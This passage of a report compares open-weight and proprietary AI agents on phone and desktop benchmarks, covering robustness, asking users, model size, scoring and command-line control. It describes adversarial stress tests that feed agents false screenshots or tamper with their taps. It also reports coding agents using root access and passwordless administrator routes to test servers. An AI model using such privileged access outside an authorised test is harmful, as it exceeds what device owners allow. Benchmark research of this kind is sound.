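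The top of that range is doubtful. For the two UI-TARS models, the paper compares its disturbed runs with clean scores published by the models' makers. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has a published score of 64.2% and completed about 28% of the disturbed tasks, which gives the 36-point drop. But in the other August paper, the same model completed only 29.7% of a similar set of tasks without disturbances, even with three attempts at each, so most of the apparent drop may come from the change of set-up. Liu and colleagues ran the six GUI-Owl models both with and without disturbances, and those models lost between 13 and 25 points.

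Some disturbances sharply reduced success in the few tasks that included them. A message notification cut the GUI-Owl models' average success from 73% to 13%, and a more compact display cut it from 59% to 12.5%. The notification result appears to rest on only five tasks, so it suggests that notifications can make these agents fail but doesn't reliably measure how often they do.

Liu and colleagues went through the failed attempts by hand and found four recurring errors:

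- The agent keeps tapping a position where the button no longer is, sometimes dozens of times.
- A tap has no effect, but the agent carries on as if it had worked.
- The agent treats an interruption as part of the task. GUI-Owl-32B, asked to record an audio clip, followed a security warning into the phone's security settings and never returned to the recorder.
- The agent closes the interruption correctly, then resumes at the wrong point or declares the task finished.

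The proposed remedy, Test-Time Introspective Recovery, needs no further training. Before each action, the same model answers four questions, one for each error: whether it is repeating itself, whether the last action worked, whether something is blocking the screen, and whether the screen still belongs to the task. If it finds a problem, it gets a few steps and an instruction to fix only that problem, for example by closing a pop-up without following its contents. Then the normal loop resumes.

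With GUI-Owl-7B, this method reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 under disturbance and from 44 to 35 without it. Because it helped about equally in both conditions, the agent still failed about 15 more tasks when disturbed. The method seems to make the agent more careful in general rather than better at handling surprises specifically, and it requires an extra check at every step.

Liu and colleagues found that open-weight agents are fragile, but they tested no proprietary models, which might have lost just as much performance. Their results therefore don't explain why proprietary agents do better on real phones.

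#### AnTrap: the same traps for both kinds of model

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included proprietary models in its tests. Its benchmark, AnTrap, extends AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and adds ten types of trap in four groups. State traps show a pop-up or hide part of the screen. Thinking traps show the agent one false screenshot, and the resulting mistaken reasoning stays in its history. Action traps move a tap or change its type before the harness carries it out. Round traps last several steps and freeze the phone, jump to another app or force the agent into a loop. Every task can still be completed, and people's success rate fell only slightly, from 94.1% without traps to an average of 93.4% across the traps.

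Sixteen models were tested, four of them proprietary, and a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. The table averages each model's losses over the trap types it faced.

| Group | Models | Average loss (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, general-purpose | 4 | 9.0 | 7.7–10.1 |
| Open-weight, general-purpose | 4 | 7.4 | 5.8–8.9 |
| Open-weight, GUI-specialised | 8 | 6.8 | 4.3–15.4 |

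Proprietary models lost slightly more points than open-weight ones, which suggests they aren't much better at recovering. GUI-specialised models lost no more than general-purpose ones, apart from the older GUI-Owl-7B, which lost 15.4 points. Sui and colleagues associate looping with specialised models, but forced loops lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 12 points and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think's by only 1.

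Four of these models also have AndroidDaily scores.

| Model | AnTrap tasks, no traps (%) | AnTrap tasks, with traps (%) | AndroidDaily (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5 | 62.4 | 21.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 66.1 | 61.7 | 19.0 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4 | 48.7 | 9.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think score almost the same on an emulator, both with and without traps, but their scores on AndroidDaily differ by 37 points. Surprises like those in AnTrap are therefore not enough to explain the gap.

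Sui and colleagues may still be right about what they saw in the logs. Counting the best of three attempts hides unreliable recovery, because an agent that recovers once in three tries gets full credit. AnTrap also uses AndroidWorld's apps, where a specialised model can recognise the right screen and get back to it. In an unfamiliar commercial app, the same model may not detect that it has made a mistake. If so, poor recovery comes partly from unfamiliarity with the app, though no experiment has yet varied recovery ability and app familiarity together.

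Gan and colleagues also tested whether training on traps makes agents more robust. They trained GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning, once on ordinary tasks and once for each trap type. Ordinary training raised GUI-Owl-7B's success rate by nearly 7 points on clean tasks but by only 2 points, to 45.3%, on tasks with pop-ups and similar interruptions. Training with those interruptions raised the success rate on interrupted tasks to 54.2%. For loops, neither kind of training changed the score by even a point.

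Gan and colleagues conclude that loops reveal a limit in the models' reasoning that training with traps can't remove. That seems too strong, because GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think is hardly affected by them. The result may have more to do with the two older 7B models and this form of training.

### Knowing when to ask or refuse

On vivo's MobileGUI-VBench, close to 40% of the queries require the agent to consult the user, and some require it to refuse. A model that has only learned to continue with the task will fail these queries, however well it operates apps. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives this as the main reason AndroidWorld scores don't carry over.

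| Model | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileGUI-VBench (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 72.4 | 82.3 | +9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.8 | 56.9 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.3 | 64.4 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | 58.0 | −23.9 |
| PhoneBuddy | 83.2 | 39.0 | −44.2 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 77.6 | 24.1 | −53.5 |

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much of these differences asking could explain. Suppose PhoneBuddy failed every query that required consulting the user and did as well on the rest as it does on AndroidWorld. Its score would be

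0.6 × 83.2 ≈ 50%

The actual score was 39.0%, so failure to ask could account for at most 33 of the 44 points, and something else must account for at least 11. For UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B, the same calculation gives 47%, which leaves 22 points unexplained. Queries that call for a refusal may explain part of the remainder.

These are upper limits, since both models may handle some of the interactive queries correctly. vivo's comparison gives only one overall score per model, so it doesn't show where each model failed. Knowing when to ask the user a question also can't explain the gap on the other tests. The screen-only part of MobileWorld leaves out tasks that require asking the user, yet in July the best proprietary service still led the best downloadable model there by 17.6 points.

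Open-weight models can also outscore proprietary ones on when to ask the user. The downloadable Qwen3.6-27B scored higher on vivo's test than Claude Opus 4.8, which did well on Alibaba's real-phone test. A strong agent can be poor at judging when to stop and ask, or its threshold for asking may differ from vivo's.

### Size

Proprietary models are probably larger than most of the open-weight ones in these comparisons, but size may not explain much of the gap between them. On AndroidDaily, larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones in the same family. The 32B version of GUI-Owl-1.5-Think scored 2.6 points higher than the 8B version, a difference of nine tasks out of 350. The 30A3 version of Step-GUI scored 0.6 points, or two tasks, higher than its 8B version.

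However, the Step-GUI pair is a weak test because the 30A3 version has only about three billion active parameters, so it probably does less computation per token than the 8B version. The number of active parameters may matter more than the total. vivo's comparison includes two versions of Qwen3.6 that differ in their number of active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileGUI-VBench (%) |
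|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 70.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3B | 73.3 | 40.7 |

The two models are level on AndroidWorld but 24 points apart on real phones. In the Qwen3.5 series, the 27B model likewise beats the 35B-A3B model by 11.5 points on vivo's test. A model with few active parameters may handle short tasks in simple apps but struggle when a request has several dependent parts.

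Beyond a certain point, though, more parameters stop helping. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and scored 64.2% on MobileGUI-VBench, the same as Qwen3.6-27B. A model with few active parameters can also score well, since BlueLM-GUI has at most three billion and scored 87.4%.

### Practice on real phones and in commercial apps

BlueLM-GUI is also the best evidence that training can close the gap. Further training by vivo raised the open-weight starting model's score by 13.8 points on AndroidWorld and by 45.2 points on MobileGUI-VBench. The starting model's size and design evidently did not hold it back on real phones.

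It is harder to tell which part of the training caused this. vivo's recordings came from real phones, but they also included verified examples of when to consult the user, and the company chose the benchmark's difficult cases from its own models' failures. Its reinforcement learning experiment, described earlier, doesn't isolate the value of physical phones either. The ideal test would train two copies of a model in the same way, one on phones and one on emulators, and compare them on a benchmark built by someone else.

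Practising in real apps isn't enough on its own. PhoneBuddy did so too, on a smaller scale, and still completed only 39.0% of vivo's tasks and 53.5% of Alibaba's. Physical phones may not be essential, since Wang and colleagues raised a model's score on real phones by 15.7 points by training it in faithful copies of commercial apps. An agent may need experience with the confirmations, nested menus and changing content of commercial apps, whether it practises in the real apps or in copies.

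Whether this explains the proprietary services' lead is unknown, because their makers disclose little about how they train for phones. AndroidDaily allows a small check, because two of its most common apps, CapCut and Douyin, belong to ByteDance and account for 61 of its 350 tasks. If access to an app's maker were a great advantage, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro should have benefited, but it scored 45.4%, well below the 62.0% of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

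### Which contrast do the scores reflect?

Sui and colleagues describe AndroidDaily's results in terms of GUI-specialised and general-purpose models. But four of their five general-purpose models are proprietary, and six of their seven specialised models are usually counted as open-weight, so the comparison is also largely one between open-weight and proprietary models.

| AndroidDaily scores | Proprietary | Open-weight |
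|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 45.4–62.0% (four models) | 33.1% (GLM-4.6V) |
| GUI-specialised | 42.3% (UI-TARS-1.5) | 9.7–29.7% (six models) |

Proprietary models lead in both rows by at least 12 points. Among the open-weight models, GLM-4.6V is only 3.4 points ahead of the best specialised one, which could be chance. On this test, the difference between proprietary and open-weight models is therefore clearer than the difference between general and specialised ones. However, two of the four cells contain only one model, and Cheng and colleagues list the 8B version of Step-GUI as open-weight, while vivo lists it as closed. If both Step-GUI models counted as proprietary, proprietary models would still lead the specialised row, with 29.1–42.3% against 9.7–22.9%. But GLM-4.6V's lead over the best specialised open-weight model would grow to 10 points, which would make specialisation look more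 important.

vivo's comparison has more models in each group. The averages below leave out Qwen3.8-Flash and GLM5.3-Flash, whose status is uncertain, and count Qwen3.8-Max as proprietary.

| Group | Models | AndroidWorld, average (%) | MobileGUI-VBench, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, general-purpose | 7 | 75.1 | 69.9 |
| Open-weight, general-purpose | 6 | 71.2 | 52.7 |
| Open-weight, GUI-specialised | 4 | 78.2 | 40.0 |

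Among the open-weight models in this table, specialised models score 7 points higher than general-purpose ones on AndroidWorld but 13 points lower on real phones. That reversal would make sense if their extra training had concentrated on apps and tasks like AndroidWorld's. Among general-purpose models, the proprietary ones are slightly ahead on AndroidWorld and 17 points ahead on real phones, which specialisation can't explain.

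BlueLM-GUI and Qwen-UI-Agent are both specialised, and each leads its maker's real-phone tests, so specialisation doesn't by itself hurt performance on real phones. Whether the gains from the extra training carry over to them seems to depend on what that training contains.

The data can't separate the effect of open or proprietary weights from the effect of the maker's resources and methods. All six open-weight general-purpose models in the table come from Alibaba, and the highest proprietary scores come from ByteDance and Google. Alibaba is the only company with more than one model of each kind, and its proprietary models have no advantage on real phones over its best open-weight one. The two proprietary models scored 49.6% and 64.2% on MobileGUI-VBench, and the open-weight model scored 64.4%.

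## How do open-weight and proprietary models compare on desktop computers?

Proprietary models lead on desktop computers too, by a few points on tasks that take a person a couple of minutes and by far more on work that takes an hour or longer. The highest current scores, all from proprietary models, are on OSWorld 2.1, the latest edition of a test of long desktop tasks. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, lists 89.3% for that model, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The page omits the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better at computer use according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model with a listed score, reached 58.3% on the previous edition, OSWorld 2.0, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

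All these scores give credit for partly finished tasks, so 89.3% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 completes nine tasks in ten.

### What changes on a desktop

Desktop programs show more controls at once than phone apps do, and the controls are smaller, so the right one is harder to click. Several windows can be open together, and the agent has to know which one will receive its typing. It can also use keyboard shortcuts and two mouse buttons, and it must save files in the right format and folder for another program to use.

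Desktop tasks also tend to take longer. In one example from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent has to submit an expense claim. To do this, it reads the company's guidelines, fills in an old-fashioned web portal, finds receipts in an email account, and matches them to charges on a bank's website. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent works, a new email changes what it should claim, and it must ask the user to resolve one inconsistency in the records. A mistake at any step can spoil the claim.

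### OSWorld and its corrected edition

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced the most widely used desktop benchmark. Its 369 tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset. A script prepares each task, for example by opening a presentation, and the agent receives a request such as duplicating the last two slides. When the agent stops, another script checks the resulting file or setting, so any route to the right result counts. Many scores cover only 361 tasks because most testers skip the eight that need a Google Drive account.

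The benchmark's tasks are short, with a median of six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and people typically needed about two minutes for each, according to a review by the research group Epoch AI. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes these by recognising that they can't be done. According to systems-analysis.ru, people completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original study and the best agent completed 12.24%.

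The checks were less reliable than XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, had expected. Websites changed or blocked automated visitors, instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct solutions. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixing about 300 such problems.

Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks in the corrected edition. One script passed any agent that reduced a spreadsheet's zoom level, even to an unreadable 10%. Another required a car rental to start and end at noon, a time that wasn't in the request. About 10% of the tasks depended on live websites, and the makers kept revising the instructions, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

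Epoch AI also found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. A high score can therefore reflect skill at programming as well as at operating a screen.

The human score isn't a firm upper limit either. The participants were college students, many of them probably new to the Linux programs, and they did the tasks before they were corrected. Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model, passed their score in April 2026 with 73.1%. This shows that it is good at these tasks, but not that it is better than an experienced office worker.

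### How OSWorld 2.0 differs

OSWorld 2.0, also called OSWorld-v2, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 31 websites for it, including email, banking and team chat, to avoid the problems with live sites. New messages can reach the agent during a task, and in some tasks a language model plays the user and answers questions.

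The scripts check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An agent gets full credit only if it passes every checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, the partial score is the average share of checkpoints the agent passes, with more important checkpoints weighted more heavily. A judge model scores about 12% of the points, such as those for whether an email suits its recipient.

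An expense claim with the right receipts and one wrong account code could earn most of the partial credit and no full credit. Full credit is also hard to earn because there are so many checkpoints. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently, it would pass all of them only a quarter of the time:

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

### The standing in July 2026

The next table combines scores from both tests. R&D World (2026) gives the OSWorld-Verified scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their models. The other scores on that test come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* and from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which lists results that the benchmark's team verified.

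| Model | Access | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, full credit (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Service only | 83.4 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Unreleased | 79.5 | 13.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Service only | 78.7 | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | 75.2 | 4.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Service only | 73.3 | 2.8 | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 73.1 | 4.6 | 22.1 |

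Claude Opus 4.8 leads MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, by 8 points on the short test but completes more than four times as many of the long tasks. However, Qwen 3.7 Plus, which is also proprietary, does no better than the two open-weight models, though XLANG Lab ran it with its reasoning mode off.

Part of the 8-point gap on the short test may come from the harness. Anthropic's reported score for Claude Mythos Preview rose nearly six points, from 79.6% to 85.4%, with a revised harness, according to Steel.dev.

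The gap also depends on which models count as open-weight. H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April, and the later Holo3.1 of the same size is open-weight. If Holo3 is too, the best open-weight model was only 5.6 points behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0% in August.

### Why a small gap becomes a large one

As on phones, errors add up over a long task. If a long task is like *k* short ones in a row, an agent that completes a share *s* of the short ones will complete *s*ᵏ of the long ones. XLANG Lab let Opus 4.8 take several actions per step for its 20.6% but tested MiniMax M3 with only one. With one action per step, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%, which makes for a fairer comparison. Its two scores imply

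*k* = ln 0.185 ÷ ln 0.834 ≈ 9.3

This is a plausible length, because Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 on the older test. For MiniMax M3, the same *k* gives

0.752^9.3 ≈ 0.07

or 7%. The 8-point gap would therefore become a ratio of about 2.6 to 1 through length alone. The actual ratio was 4 to 1, but MiniMax M3 completed only five tasks in all, so two or three more would have closed most of the difference.

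Faulty tasks in the short test may account for some of the rest. If no agent could pass 10% of its tasks, Opus 4.8 would have completed 92.7% of the remaining tasks and MiniMax M3 83.6%, so MiniMax M3 would have failed more than twice as often. Repeating the calculation with these rates gives MiniMax M3 about 2% on long tasks, less than the 4.6% it achieved. The right correction is probably smaller, since some of the faulty checks are too lenient and one system has scored 90.2%, above the 90% maximum this assumption allows. Even so, small differences in score near the top of OSWorld-Verified can mean large differences in reliability.

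Results by task length support this explanation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model that XLANG Lab plotted completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones.

Agents struggle with changing requirements as well as with long tasks. In one purchasing task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a chat message replaces one of the rules while the agent is busy with something else, and a correction then changes the budget. Agents often kept to their original plan. XLANG Lab also found that agents dropped requirements from the instructions, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of any model's activity.

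Some tasks that people find easy remain hard for agents. Agents as a group did well on only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour. For example, one travel site shows a moving pop-up. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

MiniMax M3 also failed earlier in its tasks than the proprietary models did. It earned no credit on 45% of them, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. XLANG Lab links this to the model's tendency to switch between scripts and clicks without settling on either. Better checking at the end of a task would therefore close only part of the gap with the proprietary models.

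### Which kind of credit matters?

Partial credit makes the gap between proprietary and open-weight models look smaller. With one action per step, Opus 4.8 scored 4 times as much as MiniMax M3 on full credit but 2.2 times as much on partial credit. The two measures can also rank models differently. Qwen-UI-Agent completed one more task than GPT-5.5, though its partial-credit score was 9.5 points lower.

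Partial credit is a reasonable measure when someone reviews every result, because a nearly finished spreadsheet may still save that person an hour. For an agent that submits claims or sends orders unattended, the measure should be how often it completes the whole task correctly, because nobody will be there to fix a mistake such as a wrong account code.

Recent announcements give more prominence to partial credit. According to Tabbit's list of scores from Anthropic's September launch, Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% partial credit but completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the newer edition, but it probably also left a substantial share of tasks unfinished.

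In XLANG Lab's tests, an attempt cost about $72 with Opus 4.8 and $2.40 with MiniMax M3. Dividing by the share of tasks completed gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8 and $52 for MiniMax M3. However, about one in twenty of MiniMax M3's attempts succeeded, so the cheaper model saves money only if the user can quickly identify which ones did.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Kimi K3 scored 58.3% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 22.1% for Kimi K2.6. Opus 4.8 had led the benchmark in June with 54.8%, about a month before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights. As on MobileWorld, one release closed most of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models that researchers had measured earlier in the summer.

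Proprietary models had improved by then. In Yutori's list of 3 September, Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, which puts Kimi K3 14 to 20 points behind. But the two proprietary models were tested under different conditions: OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and it notes that Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's figures and 70.2% on the offline tasks under the official settings. If Anthropic's conditions raised Fable 5.1's score by a similar amount, it was about level with GPT-6 Astra.

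Scores from OSWorld 2.0 and 2.1 shouldn't go into one ranking either. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both score about six or seven points higher on the offline tasks of version 2.1 than in their earlier results. If Kimi K3 gained as much, it would reach about 65%, some 25 points behind Fable 5.2. This is a rough estimate, but the gap is too wide for the change of version to explain.

### A second short test

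Small open-weight models do much worse when the desktop benchmark changes. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* and *Computer Use on OpenComputer* collect May 2026 results for the same models on two benchmarks.

| Model | Access | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OpenComputer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Service only | 75.0 | 68.3 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Service only | 72.5 | 64.4 | −8.1 |
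| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 73.1 | 58.8 | −14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open-weight | 56.2 | 32.3 | −23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open-weight | 41.8 | 7.8 | −34.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open-weight | 52.3 | 5.7 | −46.6 |

GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, the only GUI-specialised model in the table, beats the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B by more than 10 points on OSWorld-Verified but falls slightly behind it on OpenComputer. Its extra training seems to have helped mainly on OSWorld-Verified, the better-known test, much as training in AndroidWorld's apps helps mainly on AndroidWorld. Size also matters, since Qwen3.5-9B's score also falls by more than half on OpenComputer. Proprietary models can do poorly there too, and Gemini 3 Flash completed only 16.4% of the tasks.

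### Do the same models lead on phones?

Only some of them do. The table compares Alibaba's real-phone benchmark, MobileWorld-Real, with the two desktop tests.

| Model | MobileWorld-Real (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 92.2 | 79.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2 | Below 79.5 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 72.7 | 73.3 | 21.5 |
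| Kimi K2.6 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 22.1 |

In Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Qwen-UI-Agent leads on phones but comes second to Claude Opus 4.8 on the short desktop test. Seed 2.1 Pro, the strongest proprietary service on most of the phone tests, is behind both on that desktop test. Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on phones but 24 points behind it on the long desktop test. Kimi K2.6 trails Qwen 3.7 Plus by 10 points on phones but matches it on both desktop tests.

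Kimi K3 shows a similar split. It matches the best proprietary services tested on MobileWorld but is well behind the leaders on OSWorld 2.0. MobileWorld tasks take about 28 steps, while OSWorld 2.0 tasks take hundreds, so the model's remaining weakness may be long tasks more than desktop programs. Testing it on long phone tasks would help settle this.

Training priorities probably explain part of the rest. Alibaba trained Qwen-UI-Agent on more than 100 physical phones, while Anthropic and OpenAI market their models mainly for office work and programming. Programming skill also helps more on a desktop, where an agent can often edit a spreadsheet with a short script, than in a food delivery app, where it can only press buttons.

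## Does a phone agent have to work through the screen?

A phone agent can do many tasks without seeing or tapping the screen. In June 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks using only typed commands, about the same share as a leading open-weight GUI agent completed by tapping. But the emulator gave the coding agent free access to the data inside every app, which an ordinary phone doesn't allow.

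### Other ways to control a phone

Android is a form of Linux, so it accepts typed commands. A computer can send them to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for developers. An agent that works through this command-line interface (CLI) receives text instead of screenshots. It can list and delete files, change settings, and read information that no screen shows, such as the battery history.

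Apps can also offer functions for agents to call. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes AppFunctions, an Android feature that lets developers choose which of their apps' capabilities system agents such as Gemini can use. With a function for creating alarms, for example, an agent could supply the time directly instead of turning a dial on the screen.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which a program lists its functions and a model calls them. An agent using MCP may still work through the screen, because a function can be a tap. The connector on Anthropic's *android mcp* page, for instance, offers functions called Click, Swipe, Type and Snapshot, with a typical delay of two to four seconds between actions.

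### One task done both ways

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a request to delete the video backup_funny_zebra.mp4 from the Movies folder.

| Stage | Through the screen | By command |
|---|---|---|
| Find the video | Open the Files app, go through its menu to the Movies folder, search for the name | `ls` lists the folder's contents |
| Delete it | Choose delete and confirm | `rm` removes the file |
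| Check the result | Look for the file on the screen | `ls` lists the folder again |

The GUI agent needed seven steps and the command agent three. The same script then checked that the file was gone.

Commands work well only if the agent knows where an app keeps its data. In some attempts, the agent wrote text messages to Android's standard message database, but the messaging app kept its own. The command ran without an error, yet the messages never reached the app. Writing data to a place the app doesn't read was the command agents' most common fault, accounting for 20.7% of their classified failures. In 35.9% of the GUI agents' failures, the main problem was repeating an action that had no effect.

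### How well coding agents did without a screen

Gu and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and Terminus-2, on AndroidWorld and on MobileWorld's 117 screen-only tasks. None had been trained for phones. Their instructions explained how Android generally stores data but named none of the test's apps or tasks. The agents had simple tools for handling files and databases, four on AndroidWorld and 12 on MobileWorld, but could not take screenshots, read the accessibility tree or send taps.

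The team also ran three GUI agents on the same tasks with the same checks. The table gives averages over three runs. The "solvable" columns cover only the tasks that commands can solve (103 on AndroidWorld and 101 on MobileWorld).

| Agent | AndroidWorld (%) | Solvable (%) | MobileWorld (%) | Solvable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 71.8 | 80.9 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
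| Terminus-2, GPT-5.3 Codex | 63.2 | 71.2 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| Terminus-2, MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, by screen | 69.3 | 71.6 | 43.2 | 38.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B, by screen | 68.1 | 69.3 | 26.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, by screen | 57.8 | 62.4 | 13.3 | 11.7 |

Claude Code's lead over GUI-Owl on AndroidWorld is about three tasks, too few to mean much. On MobileWorld it is about ten. Gu and colleagues intended the interface to be the main difference between the agents, but the models also differ. Opus 4.7 was one of the strongest proprietary models of its time, while GUI-Owl has 32 billion parameters.

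A fairer comparison would run the same model both ways, and the MobileWorld leaderboard has a rough example. Opus 4.7 scored 56.4% through the screen, 4.5 points more than with commands. The two runs used different harnesses, so they don't show which method is better, but there is no sign that commands helped Opus 4.7 on these tasks.

MAI-UI-8B scored 68.1% on AndroidWorld, close to its developers' published score and far above what Lim and colleagues measured. This suggests that the published score can be reproduced in a harness that suits the model.

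Purpose-built tools helped only the model that struggled with raw commands. On AndroidWorld, they raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score by 12 to 14 points, depending on the harness, and changed the other models' scores by at most 1.4 points. Much of the benefit came from handling punctuation. When GPT-5.3 Codex had to write a note containing "Cafe L'amour" with raw commands, it spent seven steps on the apostrophe.

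The number of steps saved by using commands depended on the agent. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code averaged 15.2 steps, barely fewer than GUI-Owl's 15.5, but mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 needed 12.1 and Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex only 7.1. On MobileWorld, the command agents averaged between 24.5 and 33.5 steps and the GUI agents between 25.6 and 39.7. Gu and colleagues also prepared reference solutions, with help from a coding agent that could study earlier attempts, and these averaged only 3.7 steps on AndroidWorld and 5.6 on MobileWorld. The tested agents probably spent most of their extra steps finding out where each app kept its data.

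Cost varied more than success rate. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 cost about 55 cents per task, while mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 cost about 8 cents and completed nearly as many tasks.

### Tasks that need the screen

Gu and colleagues found no legitimate command-line solution for 13 AndroidWorld tasks and 16 MobileWorld tasks. Some need a camera, a microphone or a drawing canvas. Others depend on information that appears only on an app's own page, such as a walking time in Google Maps or the total in a shopping cart.

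However, eleven of the 29 tasks mainly require looking at a picture or video, for example to copy expenses from a photographed receipt. The agents in this test received only text, but a command agent that could open image files might manage some of these tasks.

Claude Code's scores imply that it completed none of the 29 tasks, whereas GUI-Owl completed about 6.6 of the 13 on AndroidWorld and 12 of the 16 on MobileWorld. Suppose that a combined agent used Claude Code wherever commands can work and GUI-Owl everywhere else. On AndroidWorld it would score

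(0.718 × 116 + 6.6) ÷ 116 ≈ 0.78

or 78%, and the same calculation gives 62% on MobileWorld. Both results beat either agent alone. A real combined agent would probably do a little worse, because it would sometimes choose the wrong method.

### Tasks that suit commands

Existing phone benchmarks contain only tasks that a person can reasonably do by tapping. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote 45 tasks better suited to commands, such as deleting every installation file in the Downloads folder, naming the month's three largest spending categories, or finding out who texted during yesterday's meetings.

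| Type of task | GUI agents (%) | Command agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing many items at once | 33–57 | 73–77 |
| Filtering by several conditions | 20–40 | 57–87 |
| Totals and rankings | 10–43 | 80–83 |
| Combining several apps | 0–11 | 26–48 |
| Hidden device information | 17 | 44–56 |
| All tasks | 22–33 | 61–69 |

The command agents also needed fewer steps, averaging 10.7 per task compared with 18.6 for the GUI agents. MiniMax M2.7 scored 66.7%, only one task behind Opus 4.7's 68.9%, although it was far behind on MobileWorld. A cheaper model may therefore be enough for work that is mainly searching files and databases.

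The team chose types of task that are poorly suited to working through a screen, so the results show that commands can be much better, but not how often a phone's owner would benefit from them. All three GUI agents also used open-weight models, and a leading proprietary model working through the screen might have narrowed the gap.

### The access that commands require

The coding agents depended on privileges that a phone's owner would rarely grant. The emulators ran with root access (full administrator control), so the agents could read and edit any app's private database, such as the one where an expense tracker stores its records.

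On MobileWorld, the agents could also run commands on the servers behind the apps. An agent could change a workplace chat directly in the server's database, and its instructions recommended administrator routes that needed no password. This works because the servers belong to the test. Outsiders have no such access to a shopping or social media company's servers, so Claude Code's 51.9% is weak evidence of how it would do with commercial apps.

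Without root access, ADB still reaches shared files, many settings and some system data, such as contacts. Gu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary phone, so it is unclear how much of the 71.8% score on AndroidWorld would remain. They also acknowledge that commands can't reach functions that an app offers only through its screens.

### Combining taps with commands and functions

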